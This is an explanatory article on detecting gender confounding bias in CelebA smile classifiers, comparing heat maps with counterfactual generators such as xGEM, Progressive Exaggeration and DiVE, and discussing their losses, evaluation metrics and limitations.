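# Using explanations to detect confounding bias in image classifiers

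## How a smile detector comes to rely on gender

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as photographs of people who are smiling and people who are not. Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. Because these adjustments depend only on whether the answers match, the network can score well by using some other feature that accompanies the right answer in the examples, and it may never learn the intended one.

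Researchers call the result a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect cases from earlier work. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A pneumonia detector for chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, which also had different rates of pneumonia among their patients.

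The problem tends not to show up in test scores, because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and contain the same coincidence. One way to look for it is to generate "what if" images, versions of a picture altered so that the classifier's answer changes, and see what had to be different. A smile detector that relies on gender is a common test case for this approach, because researchers can build in the fault deliberately and anyone can judge whether a face is smiling.

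### The classifier and the faces

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) treat the classifier as a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns the probability *f*(*x*) = P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the label "smiling". If *f*(*x*) = 0.9, the classifier assigns a 90% probability that the face is smiling. Images that score above 0.5 are classified as smiling, and those that score exactly 0.5 form the decision boundary.

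The faces come from CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, which Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) for research on facial attributes. Each photograph has forty yes-or-no labels, including "Smiling", "Eyeglasses", "Wearing Hat" and "Male". Liu and colleagues credit the labels to a professional labelling company, and *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) quotes that line as the only description of the labelling process. *Fairness GAN* (2018) adds, citing another publication, that the company recruited fifty paid labellers in mainland China, men and women aged 20 to 30.

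The smile-detector experiments depend on the "Male" label, which records how a face looked to a labeller. "Female" is the absence of that label, so "gender" in these experiments means a labeller's binary judgement of appearance. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the label captures neither biological sex nor the gender with which the person identifies, and that the documentation gives little information on how labellers settled ambiguous cases.

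That judgement draws on many visible details, including the beards, hairstyle, chin and eyebrow shape, and makeup that Delzer and Bender mention. Some of these nearly determine the gender label in CelebA. According to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), women appear in 99% of the images labelled "Wearing Lipstick" and in practically none of those labelled "Goatee". The neural network system that Liu and colleagues built in 2014 predicted "Male" correctly for 98% of test images and "Smiling" for 92%. Gender was, if anything, easier to predict than smiling, which makes it a plausible shortcut for a network trained on data in which the two are correlated.

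### Accuracy, overall and by group

Smiling is the target attribute, the one the classifier should detect. Gender is a confounding attribute when it is correlated with smiling in the training data but is not part of what smiling means. Confounding bias is the classifier's reliance on gender when it predicts smiling. Singla and colleagues also consider medicine, where a physician who uses a program to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from scans needs to know whether it responds to signs of the disease or only to signs of age.

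A classifier's test accuracy can completely hide its reliance on gender. An imaginary classifier that ignores the mouth and labels every man "smiling" and every woman "not smiling" would score 100% on 200 faces where all the smilers are men and all the non-smilers are women. It would score only 50% on 200 faces with equal numbers of men and women, half of each smiling.

| Group | Faces in the linked set | Faces in the balanced set | Classifier's answer | Accuracy in the group |
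|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling men | 100 | 50 | smiling | 100% |
| Smiling women | 0 | 50 | not smiling | 0% |
| Non-smiling men | 0 | 50 | smiling | 0% |
| Non-smiling women | 100 | 50 | not smiling | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 50% | | |

The classifier scores 100% on the linked set but only 50% on the balanced set, no better than chance. Random guessing would score about 50% in each of the four groups, but the last column shows that the classifier scores 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, which is the pattern of a classifier that relies only on gender.

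A classifier can score well using only gender even if the link between gender and smiling is imperfect. If the link holds for a share *p* of the images, the classifier labels exactly that share correctly. With *p* at 98%, its overall accuracy would look like that of a very good smile detector.

Delzer and Bender created a real example by adding a watermark to CelebA faces. In 98% of cases, the watermark was mostly opaque for smiling faces and mostly transparent for the others. A smile classifier trained on 800 of these images scored 94.0% on 200 validation images with the same link, but only 51.3% on a balanced test set of 19,400 images and 7.3% on the group where it did worst. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported the same kind of drop in a blond-hair detector, which was close to perfect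 on data with the planted link and fell to as low as 50% on data without it.

Accuracy by group is therefore a good test for confounding bias, but only if the auditor already suspects the right attribute and has labels for it. If the auditor of the gender-reading classifier splits the linked set by eyeglasses instead, every group scores 100% and nothing looks wrong. On the balanced set, if glasses are equally common among men and women, every group scores about 50%, so the auditor learns that the classifier is failing but not why. Even splitting the linked set by gender hardly helps, because the two groups that would reveal the problem are empty. Delzer and Bender's validation set had only two images in each of these groups, too few to measure accuracy.

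*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes two further practical obstacles: group labels are often unavailable, and each additional misleading link divides the data into smaller groups. An auditor checking ten yes-or-no attributes jointly with the smile would have 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 groups. Even CelebA would supply fewer than a hundred images per group on average, and rare combinations would have none.

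### A bias planted on purpose

A method that claims to reveal unsuspected biases needs to be tested on a case where the bias is already known. Singla and colleagues created one by training two classifiers for the same task. They trained the biased classifier on data in which every smiling face was a man's, and the unbiased one on data spread evenly across genders. They evaluated both on the same validation set, so differences in the explanations could not come from differences in the faces.

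Testing an explanation method on both the biased and unbiased classifiers can reveal two kinds of failure. The method may miss the gender bias built into the first classifier, or it may falsely report gender bias in the second, perhaps because its image generator tends to alter gender whenever it alters a smile. Testing only the biased classifier would not show whether the method had detected the bias or the gender changes came from the generator.

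Singla and colleagues do not specify the gender of the non-smiling faces in the biased training data, which affects how well gender alone predicts smiling. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, rebuilt the pair with smiling men and non-smiling women, the linked set in the table above, where gender alone always gives the right answer. If the non-smilers had been half men and half women, and as numerous as the smilers, gender alone would have been right for only 75% of the training images, and the network could have improved by learning something about mouths too. Delzer and Bender's watermark experiment suggests that a bias in only one class can still do a good deal of damage. When nearly all the smiling faces had one kind of watermark and the non-smiling faces were evenly split, balanced accuracy was 59.4%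 instead of 51.3%, and the worst group scored 1.0%.

A planted link does not guarantee that the classifier depends on it completely. Delzer and Bender also trained a blond-hair classifier on data where gender matched hair colour in 98% of cases. Its test accuracy, averaged over the four groups, was 72.7%, compared with 51.3% for the watermarked smile classifier. They attribute the difference to gender being visually complex, since a network has to assemble it from many smaller cues, while a watermark is a single simple cue. The comparison is loose, because hair colour may also be easier to learn than a smile. Still, it is a reason to treat "biased" as a description of the training data first, and to measure how much the trained classifier relies on gender.

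The direction of the planted link also matters, because women seem to smile more than men in CelebA as it stands. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* reports that women make up 65% of the images labelled "Smiling". Their share of the whole dataset appears to be lower, since they account for 53% of the images labelled "Blurry" and 56% of those labelled "Narrow Eyes", two labels with no obvious tie to gender. Advertising images show the same tendency. In *Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media* (2019), face-analysis software rated smiles from 0 to 100, and female models averaged 55.6 against 42.8 for male models, with wide variation within each group.

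The biased classifier learned from smiling men, which reverses CelebA's natural link between smiling and women. Rodríguez and colleagues say their version reflects the expectation that women should smile, but that expectation would produce smiling women. The reversal is useful for a test because a classifier or generator that had only learned CelebA's own pattern would make faces more feminine as the smile grew. If the faces become more masculine instead, the planted data are the most likely cause.

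This design is less realistic than an actual audit. Outside the laboratory, an auditor would more often meet a partial link between smiling and gender in the familiar direction, such as CelebA's own, than a total one in the opposite direction. The auditor would also lack an unbiased classifier for comparison, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. A company that could train a classifier it knew to be free of the bias would presumably use that one. The auditor therefore has to detect the bias from explanations of a single classifier, where it will be harder to see than in a clear contrast between two rows of pictures, one for each classifier.

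### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's prediction is a slightly altered version of the image that changes the prediction. Bender and colleagues write it as *x*′ = *x* + *δx*, where *δx* is a minimal change that moves the prediction to another class. Suppose the biased smile classifier gives an unsmiling woman's face a score of 0.1. If a version with a heavier jaw, shorter hair and the same closed mouth scores 0.8, comparing the two images shows that the classifier responded to the jaw, the hair or both, rather than to a smile.

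Not every altered image is useful. Rodríguez and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, name three requirements and illustrate them with a smile classifier that sunglasses can confuse:

- The counterfactual must be valid, meaning that it does change the prediction. Adding sunglasses counts if the classifier's answer flips.
- It must be close to the original (their word is "proximal"). Turning the photograph through ninety degrees alters only one thing, but the result no longer looks like the original picture.
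- It must be sparse, altering as few attributes as possible. An image that adds sunglasses, a hat and a beard together leaves the viewer guessing which of them mattered.

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is true. Delzer and Bender show a valid counterfactual in which the mouth is unchanged and only the watermark becomes more opaque, yet the classifier's answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling". Anyone looking at the picture can see that the person is still not smiling, and this disagreement with the classifier is the evidence of bias.

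The altered image should also look like a real photograph, with changes that a person can see. Otherwise, the smallest *δx* is often noise that flips the answer but is too faint to see. Images altered this way, called adversarial examples, show a weakness in the network but not whether it uses smiles or gender. Counterfactual methods therefore usually make their changes with a generator, a model that has learned what realistic images look like.

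These requirements can conflict when gender is the confounding attribute. Adding a smile alters a small part of the face, while changing gender alters the hair, skin, brows and jaw. A method that looks for the smallest change may therefore add a smile even when the classifier also responds to gender. Rodríguez and colleagues call a counterfactual that changes only the target attribute a trivial explanation. It is valid, close and sparse, but the auditor learns from it only that a smile detector detects smiles. Sparsity is also a problem because changing a woman to a man, which a viewer sees as one change, affects a dozen of CelebA's labels. Experimenters therefore usually count gender as a single attribute and use a separate classifier to identify it in the altered faces. The confounding metric is the share of faces whose gender has changed.

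### What a heat map leaves out

The older and more common kind of explanation is a heat map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the classifier's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a widely used technique, divides the output score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this for each layer down to the pixels. The total stays the same throughout, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

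Inspecting the maps can work well when the confounding attribute occupies its own part of the image. In Delzer and Bender's watermarked faces, the maps highlight the bottom right corner, where no part of a smile could be, so the problem is easy to see.

The cues for smiling and gender overlap at the mouth. The shape of the lips shows whether a person is smiling, while lipstick, a moustache or stubble in the same small area helps predict the "Male" label. A heat map has only one number for each pixel, so if the classifier uses both the curve of the lips and the lipstick, the map shows their combined relevance. A detector that used only the smile would also be expected to produce a bright mouth. The rest of the face offers little help, since Liu and colleagues found that the regions important for "Male" are spread across the whole face. Park and He met the same limit with heat maps for a classifier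 of CelebA's "Attractive" label. For young women, the maps centred on the nose and mouth, but Park and He note that this did not identify which property of the nose or mouth the classifier was using.

Bender and colleagues similarly note that if a classifier relies on how opaque a watermark is, a highlighted corner does not show whether the classifier found a strong mark or a faint one. When they shifted the brightness or colour of whole photographs, the maps highlighted the entire image.

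Delzer and Bender used spectral relevance analysis, which automatically sorts the heat maps of many images into clusters, hoping that each cluster would correspond to one strategy of the classifier. The technique can use maps from deeper layers of the network, where features that overlap in the picture may be separate. For the blond-hair classifiers, whose confounding attribute was gender, they could not obtain clusters good enough to label the images.

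Bender and colleagues turned to counterfactuals in a toxicology project after heat maps proved inconclusive. Their system found and classified about 1,600 ovarian follicles in microscope images of rat tissue. A pathologist tells a "growing" follicle from a "primordial" one by counting the layers of granulosa cells around it. The heat maps did not show the system using those layers, which suggested that it was using something else, but they did not reveal what. When the researchers generated counterfactuals, the generator turned a primordial follicle into a growing one by enlarging it, without adding any cells. Size correlates with maturity in these images but does not define it, much as gender correlates with smiling in the planted data.

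The comparison between the two kinds of explanation was not quite fair, because they explained different models. The heat maps explained the original detection system, a YOLO-type network, while the counterfactuals explained a second classifier, which the researchers had trained on cropped images with everything outside the follicle blacked out. The second classifier may have relied on size even if the first did not, and the black surround may have made size easier to detect.

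Later work supports the finding that the second kind of classifier relies on size. In a version of the dataset with 1,507 images, Delzer and Bender counted 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, and 117 small and 459 large growing ones. Classifying by size alone would be right for 82% of them. Their own classifier, trained on similarly masked images, scored 84.5% on test images overall and 48.1% in its worst group. These group figures confirm the weakness that the counterfactuals suggested in classifiers trained this way, but they were available only because someone had by then labeled the follicles by size. It is still unknown whether the original detection system shared the weakness.

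## Progressive Exaggeration: a generator trained to move the smile score

Many generators produce an image from a short list of numbers, called its latent code. Nearby codes tend to produce similar images. The set of all possible codes is the latent space, and an encoder maps a given photograph to a point in it. With a generator and an encoder, a researcher can alter a face by changing its code instead of its pixels. The result is still a face the generator can produce, which helps avoid the faint noise of an adversarial example.

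### Searching the latent space with xGEM

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used this idea to explain classifiers. Their method, xGEM, searches for the code *z* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*L*(*x*, *G*(*z*)) + *λ* · *ℓ*(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y*<sub>target</sub>)

The generator *G* produces the image *G*(*z*) from the code *z*, and *L* measures how much that image differs from the original photograph *x*. The loss *ℓ* measures how far the classifier *f*'s output for *G*(*z*) is from the desired answer *y*<sub>target</sub>, for instance "smiling". The weight of *ℓ* relative to *L* is set by *λ*.

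The search starts from the code of the original photograph. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each number of the code would raise or lower the sum (the gradient), then shifts the code slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. The explanation is the picture at the point where the classifier's answer flips.

Joshi and colleagues illustrated the advantage with artificial data in which every point lay on a parabola. The latent code was a single number giving the position along the curve. An adversarial search left the curve on its way to the decision boundary, while xGEM moved along the curve until it crossed the boundary.

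The xGEM generator is trained on photographs alone, without the classifier, so one generator can serve several classifiers. Joshi and colleagues used the same generator to compare two hair-colour classifiers. The biased one was trained on faces in which all the black-haired people were men and all the blond people were women, and the other on all the black-haired and blond faces in CelebA. In their examples, faces changed gender as they crossed the biased classifier's boundary but not the other's. Since the generator was the same, the difference must have come from the classifiers.

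xGEM can only show images that its generator can produce, which Joshi and colleagues list as a limitation. Singla and colleagues tried xGEM on the smile detector with a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and a generator trained together to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The faces came out blurry, as is common with standard VAEs.

The blur comes from how training penalises errors, usually by the squared difference between the redrawn and original pixels. A code has fewer numbers than a picture has pixels, so different photographs can share nearly the same code, and the generator has to draw one picture for all of them. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the picture with the smallest expected penalty is their average. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a lip is black (0) in half of these photographs and white (1) in the other half. Drawing it grey (0.5)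 gives a penalty of 0.25 every time. Drawing it black or white gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. Training therefore pushes the VAE towards grey, although none of the photographs has a grey pixel there.

*Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives a related reason. Most of the variation in natural images lies in broad areas of light and dark, so these dominate the penalty and fine detail contributes little to it. Stubble and the edges of lipstick are fine detail, so a blurry explanation could hide some of the cues that an auditor of a smile detector needs to see.

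### A generator that takes the score as an input

Singla and colleagues replaced the search with a generator that takes the desired score as an input. A user chooses a change *δ* in the classifier's score, and the generator produces a new face, *x*<sub>*δ*</sub>, which should score *f*(*x*) + *δ*. Increasing *δ* gives a series of faces that the classifier rates as more and more likely to be smiling, which is the "progressive exaggeration" of the title.

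An encoder *E* first compresses the 128-by-128-pixel photograph into a code *E*(*x*). The program also divides the range of possible scores, from 0 to 1, into equal bins. If the bins are 0.1 wide, a face that scores 0.12 is in the second bin, and a request to raise its score by 0.8 makes the tenth bin the target. *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, *δ*) is the number of the bin that contains *f*(*x*) + *δ*, so *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, 0) is the bin of the original face. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021), which built on the method, kept the bins because generators of this type usually handle a choice between categories better than a continuous number.

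The generator *G* then redraws the face from the code and the bin number:

*x*<sub>*δ*</sub> = *G*(*E*(*x*), *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, *δ*))

It has five blocks of layers, and in each block the bin number determines how the network rescales its intermediate values. The same code therefore gives a different face for each bin.

Training requires one more network, the discriminator *D*, which receives an image and a bin number and returns a rating. It learns to give high ratings to real photographs paired with their actual bins, and low ratings to generated faces paired with the bins the user requested. The generator learns to draw faces that get high ratings. This pair of competing networks is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Because the discriminator receives the bin number as well as the image, it should give even a realistic unsmiling face a low rating in the top bin if the real photographs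 in that bin show smiles.

The discriminator reduces the image to a list of features, *φ*(*x*), and uses them to compute a rating with two parts. One part assesses how realistic the image is, regardless of its bin. The other, *r*(*c* | *x*), assesses how well the image fits its bin. For bin number *k*, *r*(*c* | *x*) is the sum of **v**<sub>*i*</sub> · *φ*(*x*) over all *i* below *k*, where each **v**<sub>*i*</sub> is a list of learned weights. Each bin's sum includes all the terms of the bin below plus one more, so the network treats the bins as ordered steps rather than unrelated categories.

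### Three requirements and their losses

Singla and colleagues set three requirements for the generated faces: they should look real, they should produce the requested change in score, and reversing the change should bring back the original. Each requirement has at least one loss, a number that measures how badly the networks fail to meet it.

For realism, the discriminator's loss on a real photograph and a generated face is

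max(0, 1 − *D*(*x*, *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, 0))) + max(0, 1 + *D*(*x*<sub>*δ*</sub>, *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, *δ*))),

which falls to zero once it rates the photograph at 1 or more and the generated face at −1 or less. The loss for the encoder and generator is −*D*(*x*<sub>*δ*</sub>, *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, *δ*)), so they improve by raising the rating of the generated face. The label *L*<sub>cGAN</sub> covers this contest, with "c" for "conditional" because everything depends on the bin.

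The loss for the score is

*L*<sub>*f*</sub> = *r*(*c* | *x*) + *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*f*(*x*) + *δ* ‖ *f*(*x*<sub>*δ*</sub>)).

Its first term is the discriminator's measure of fit to the bin. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. If *q* is the requested probability of a smile and *p* is the probability the classifier gives the new face, the divergence is *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). When *q* is 0.9, the penalty is zero if the new face scores 0.9, about 0.23 if it scores 0.6 and about 1.76 if it scores 0.1. Only this term requires running the classifier on the new face.

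The third requirement has two losses:

*L*<sub>rec</sub> = ‖*x* − *G*(*E*(*x*), *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, 0))‖<sub>1</sub>

*L*<sub>cyc</sub> = ‖*x* − *G*(*E*(*x*<sub>*δ*</sub>), *c*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, 0))‖<sub>1</sub>

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The reconstruction loss, *L*<sub>rec</sub>, measures the difference between the original photograph and the generator's output when the user requests no change. The cycle loss, *L*<sub>cyc</sub>, measures the difference between the original photograph and the generator's output when it is given the altered face and the original bin.

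The combined objective is

min<sub>*E*,*G*</sub> max<sub>*D*</sub> *λ*<sub>cGAN</sub>*L*<sub>cGAN</sub> + *λ*<sub>*f*</sub>*L*<sub>*f*</sub> + *λ*<sub>rec</sub>*L*<sub>rec</sub> + *λ*<sub>rec</sub>*L*<sub>cyc</sub>.

Training adjusts the encoder and generator to lower the total and the discriminator to raise it. The three *λ*s are weights, which Singla and colleagues set to 1 for realism, 1 for the score and 100 for the two losses that compare pixels.

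### One face under two classifiers

For example, an unsmiling woman's face might score 0.1 with both the unbiased classifier and the biased one, which was trained on smiling men. The auditor then asks for versions of her face that score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each request uses the same code for her face and changes only the bin number.

If the biased classifier relies on gender, a heavier jaw and shorter hair will raise its score and so reduce the divergence term in *L*<sub>*f*</sub>. The real photographs in its top bins are mostly of smiling men, so both masculine features and a smile improve the discriminator's rating there. The series should therefore end with a smiling man who has the woman's pose and background. The cycle loss does little to prevent this, because the request to return to the bottom bin, where most faces are women's, already indicates that the original was probably a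 woman.

With the unbiased classifier, changing the jaw does not change the smile score. If the top bin contains as many smiling women as smiling men, changing the gender does not improve the discriminator's rating either. It also makes the original image harder to reconstruct, because the bottom bin contains both men and women, so the bin number does not indicate the original gender. The cycle loss, which has a weight of 100, would penalise the resulting errors. The generator can therefore raise the score with the least loss by redrawing only the mouth.

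In the examples that Singla and colleagues published, the faces change gender as the smile grows for the biased classifier but not for the unbiased one. This pattern was much weaker across the whole validation set, where a separate gender classifier found a change in 12% of the faces made to smile for the biased classifier and 7% for the unbiased one. A generator can evidently raise the biased classifier's smile score most of the time without changing the apparent gender, perhaps because that classifier also responds to smiles.

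The method also produces only one series per face, which is a problem if a classifier relies on more than one confounding attribute. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face had blond hair or bangs and every other face had neither. They modified Progressive Exaggeration so that it could produce two different series, but both showed the same change.

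### Image quality and identity

To compare image quality, Singla and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, turns every real and generated image into a list of features. As *F?D* (2023) explains, the calculation then treats each set of features as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and measures the distance between the two clouds:

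FID = ‖*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>2</sub>‖² + Tr(*Σ*<sub>1</sub> + *Σ*<sub>2</sub> − 2(*Σ*<sub>1</sub>*Σ*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

Here *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>2</sub> are the centres of the real and generated clouds, *Σ*<sub>1</sub> and *Σ*<sub>2</sub> are the covariance matrices that describe their shapes, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two identical sets have an FID of 0.

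Progressive Exaggeration also checked whether each altered face still looked like the same person. A face-recognition network turned the original and altered faces into lists of features, and a pair passed if the cosine distance between its two lists was below 0.5. Another measure, latent closeness, was how often an altered face was nearer in latent space to its own original than to any other altered face.

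| Smile classifier | xGEM | Progressive Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| FID, faces scoring 0.9 or more | 111.0 | 46.9 |
| FID, faces scoring 0.1 or less | 112.9 | 56.3 |
| FID, all faces | 106.3 | 35.8 |
| Face verification | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| Latent closeness | 88.2% | 88.0% |

Singla and colleagues attribute xGEM's failure in face verification to blur, which removed the detail that identifies a person. Its faces were about as close to their originals in latent space as Progressive Exaggeration's were, so the failure does not mean that xGEM drew other people.

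Much of the gap in FID seems to reflect the particular VAE. Singla and colleagues used a publicly available VAE with its default settings, extended from 64-pixel-square images to 128. When Rodríguez and colleagues gave xGEM the encoder and decoder architecture of their own system, DiVE, xGEM's overall FID on smiling fell from 106.3 to 66.9, closing more than half of the gap. On a classifier of young and old faces, it fell from 117.9 to 59.5, close to Progressive Exaggeration's 53.4. DiVE also uses a VAE. Its FID on smiling was 55.9 with a pixel-based penalty but 29.4 with one that compares features from another network. This supports the explanation of blur given above and indicates that the penalty was a bigger problem than searching a latent space.

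FID is an imperfect measure of quality, especially for counterfactuals. A method that returned every photograph unaltered would have an overall FID of 0. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that counterfactuals tend to get misleadingly good scores because they share most of their pixels with the originals. Newer evaluations therefore often add a split version, which compares counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the real photographs in the other half. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) showed that FID can fall substantially without any improvement in the images, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) collects evidence that it is particularly unreliable for faces, which differ from the pictures in ImageNet. The large difference between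 106.3 and 35.8, together with visible blur, is still good evidence that the faces from Progressive Exaggeration were better, though a difference of a few points would not be.

A generator can also do well on face verification by changing the face very little. Singla and colleagues varied the generator's loss weights for the young-or-old classifier. With the score loss switched off, verification rose from 72.2% to 99.4% and FID improved from 53.4 to 44.9. This is probably because training put less emphasis on changing the score, so the generator could leave the face almost as it was. With the two pixel losses switched off, verification fell to 0%. In between, the results were erratic. A weight of 10 on the pixel losses gave 88.8%, better than the 72.2% for the chosen weight of 100, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of these figures.

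A face that changes gender may no longer pass as the same person, so a generator that faithfully exposes a gender bias could score worse on verification than one that only adds a smile.

These measures therefore need to be read alongside how closely the generator meets the requested scores. Singla and colleagues plotted requested against actual scores and found an almost perfect match for age but a looser one for smiling. Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured the match for their smile classifier, which was biased towards blond hair and bangs. The correlation between requested and actual scores was 0.85, and the mean squared error was 0.060, a typical miss of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator was more reliable at flipping the classifier's answer than at hitting an exact score, with 99.2% of the faces falling on the intended side of the decision boundary.

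### Access, cost and training data

Singla and colleagues describe the method as model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's output and the gradient of that output with respect to the image, not the values of the classifier's inner layers. But obtaining gradients usually requires a copy of the network, so an outside auditor who can only submit photographs and see the classifier's outputs could not train the generator as described.

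The method also needs a new generator for each classifier, because the classifier's scores shape the generator's training. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this retraining as resource-intensive and complex. It notes that searches through a fixed generator, such as xGEM, avoid the retraining but can stall where the gradients become too small to guide the search. Newer methods have largely moved away from training a GAN for each classifier. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as the dominant approach, and reuses an existing one without further training.

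In a laboratory test, the extra computation matters less than having different generators for the biased and unbiased classifiers. A difference between the two classifiers' explanations could come from the generators instead of the classifiers. This cannot happen with xGEM because both classifiers share a generator.

Rodríguez and colleagues raise a related objection, that the generator learns from the same data as the classifier. Suppose a classifier trained only on smiling men and non-smiling women had learned to use only the mouth. Its top bins would still contain only men, because every smiling face in the data is a man's. The discriminator would give masculine faces better ratings in those bins, and the generator could learn to change gender along with the smile. The auditor would see a woman turn into a man and wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on gender.

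Singla and colleagues acknowledge that a GAN trained on biased data will reproduce the bias. They cite *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018), which warns that GANs that convert one kind of medical image into another can add or remove signs of disease, because they learn to match the mix of healthy and sick patients in the target images. Similarly, a generator trained to move a smile detector's score could make faces look more male or female to match the mix of men and women in the top bin.

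A fairer test would train both generators on the same faces, with smiling and gender unrelated, and use each classifier only to assign the bins and supply the score loss. A classifier that used only the mouth would then put equal numbers of men and women in its top bins, while one that relied on gender would still put mostly men there.

Rodríguez and colleagues came close to this test with DiVE, whose generator was not trained on the biased data. In their examples, the faces still changed gender for the biased classifier but not for the unbiased one. This suggests that a classifier trained on such data learns to rely on gender, although they trained their own pair of classifiers instead of using the original pair. For the original pair, we cannot tell from the Progressive Exaggeration faces how much of the gender change came from the classifier and how much from the photographs used to train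 the generator.

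## Later generators: searching beyond the smile and using diffusion models

Rodríguez and colleagues built DiVE because xGEM and Progressive Exaggeration tended to give trivial explanations, such as adding a smile to change a smile detector's prediction. A more useful explanation would change the prediction without altering the mouth.

### DiVE's three losses

DiVE (Diverse Valuable Explanations) produces several explanations for each face. Like xGEM, it searches the latent space of a VAE. Rodríguez and colleagues train this VAE without attribute labels, using a variant called *β*-TCVAE that discourages the 128 numbers in the latent code from depending on one another. Ideally, the latent space is then disentangled, meaning that each number controls one recognisable property, such as hair length or the width of the smile. Rodríguez and colleagues concede that training on unlabelled pictures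 cannot guarantee this disentanglement.

For a photograph with code *z*, DiVE looks for *n* different changes to the code, *ε*<sub>1</sub> to *ε*<sub>*n*</sub>. The decoder *D* turns each into a picture, *x̃*<sub>*i*</sub> = *D*(*z* + *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>). Gradient descent then adjusts the changes to lower

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*<sub>CF</sub> + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*<sub>prox</sub> + *α* *L*<sub>div</sub>.

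The counterfactual loss *L*<sub>CF</sub> is the cross-entropy between the desired answer and the classifier's score. If the desired answer is "smiling", it equals −ln *f*(*x̃*<sub>*i*</sub>), which is 2.30 for a score of 0.1 and 0.11 for a score of 0.9.

The proximity loss is

*L*<sub>prox</sub> = ‖*x* − *x̃*<sub>*i*</sub>‖<sub>1</sub> + *γ*‖*ε*<sub>*i*</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>.

Its first term keeps the picture close to the original. The second pushes most entries of *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> towards zero, so each explanation changes only a few properties.

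The diversity loss compares every pair of changes:

*L*<sub>div</sub> = √( Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> ( *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> · *ε*<sub>*j*</sub> / (‖*ε*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ ‖*ε*<sub>*j*</sub>‖) )² )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two changes. It is 1 if both widen the smile through the same latent number, and 0 if one widens the smile and the other lengthens the hair through a different number. The loss therefore favours explanations that change different latent numbers. All the explanations could still add smiles, because a smile may depend on several latent numbers, such as one for the lips and another for the cheeks.

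### Locking the strongest directions

To get past the smile, Rodríguez and colleagues measure how strongly the classifier's answer depends on each latent number and then lock some of the numbers during the search. Their measure is the Fisher information matrix,

**F** = E[ ∇<sub>*z*</sub> ln *p*(*y* | *z*) ∇<sub>*z*</sub> ln *p*(*y* | *z*)<sup>T</sup> ],

averaged over photographs, their codes and the classifier's two possible answers. For one code with score *p*, the diagonal entry for latent number *k* works out to

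(∂*p*/∂*z*<sub>*k*</sub>)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

On the decision boundary, where *p* = 0.5, a latent number that changes the score by 0.2 per unit has a matrix entry of 0.2²/0.25 = 0.16. One that changes it by 0.02 has an entry of 0.0016, so a tenfold difference in effect becomes a hundredfold difference in the matrix.

A version called DiVE<sub>Fisher</sub> sorts the latent numbers by these entries, cuts the list into *n* equal chunks and holds a different chunk fixed for each explanation. With eight explanations, the 16 most influential numbers are fixed for one, the next 16 for another, and so on.

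DiVE<sub>FisherSpectral</sub> also uses the off-diagonal entries, which indicate how strongly two latent numbers jointly affect the classifier's answer. It groups the numbers by spectral clustering, and each explanation can change only the numbers in its own group. If all the numbers that make up a smile are in one group, the other explanations cannot change the smile.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier of CelebA's "Young" label. They counted an explanation as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction and the new prediction differed from that of a second face classifier, trained on far more data. For example, an explanation would count if it changed the "Young" classifier's prediction for a face from old to young but the second classifier still classified the face as old.

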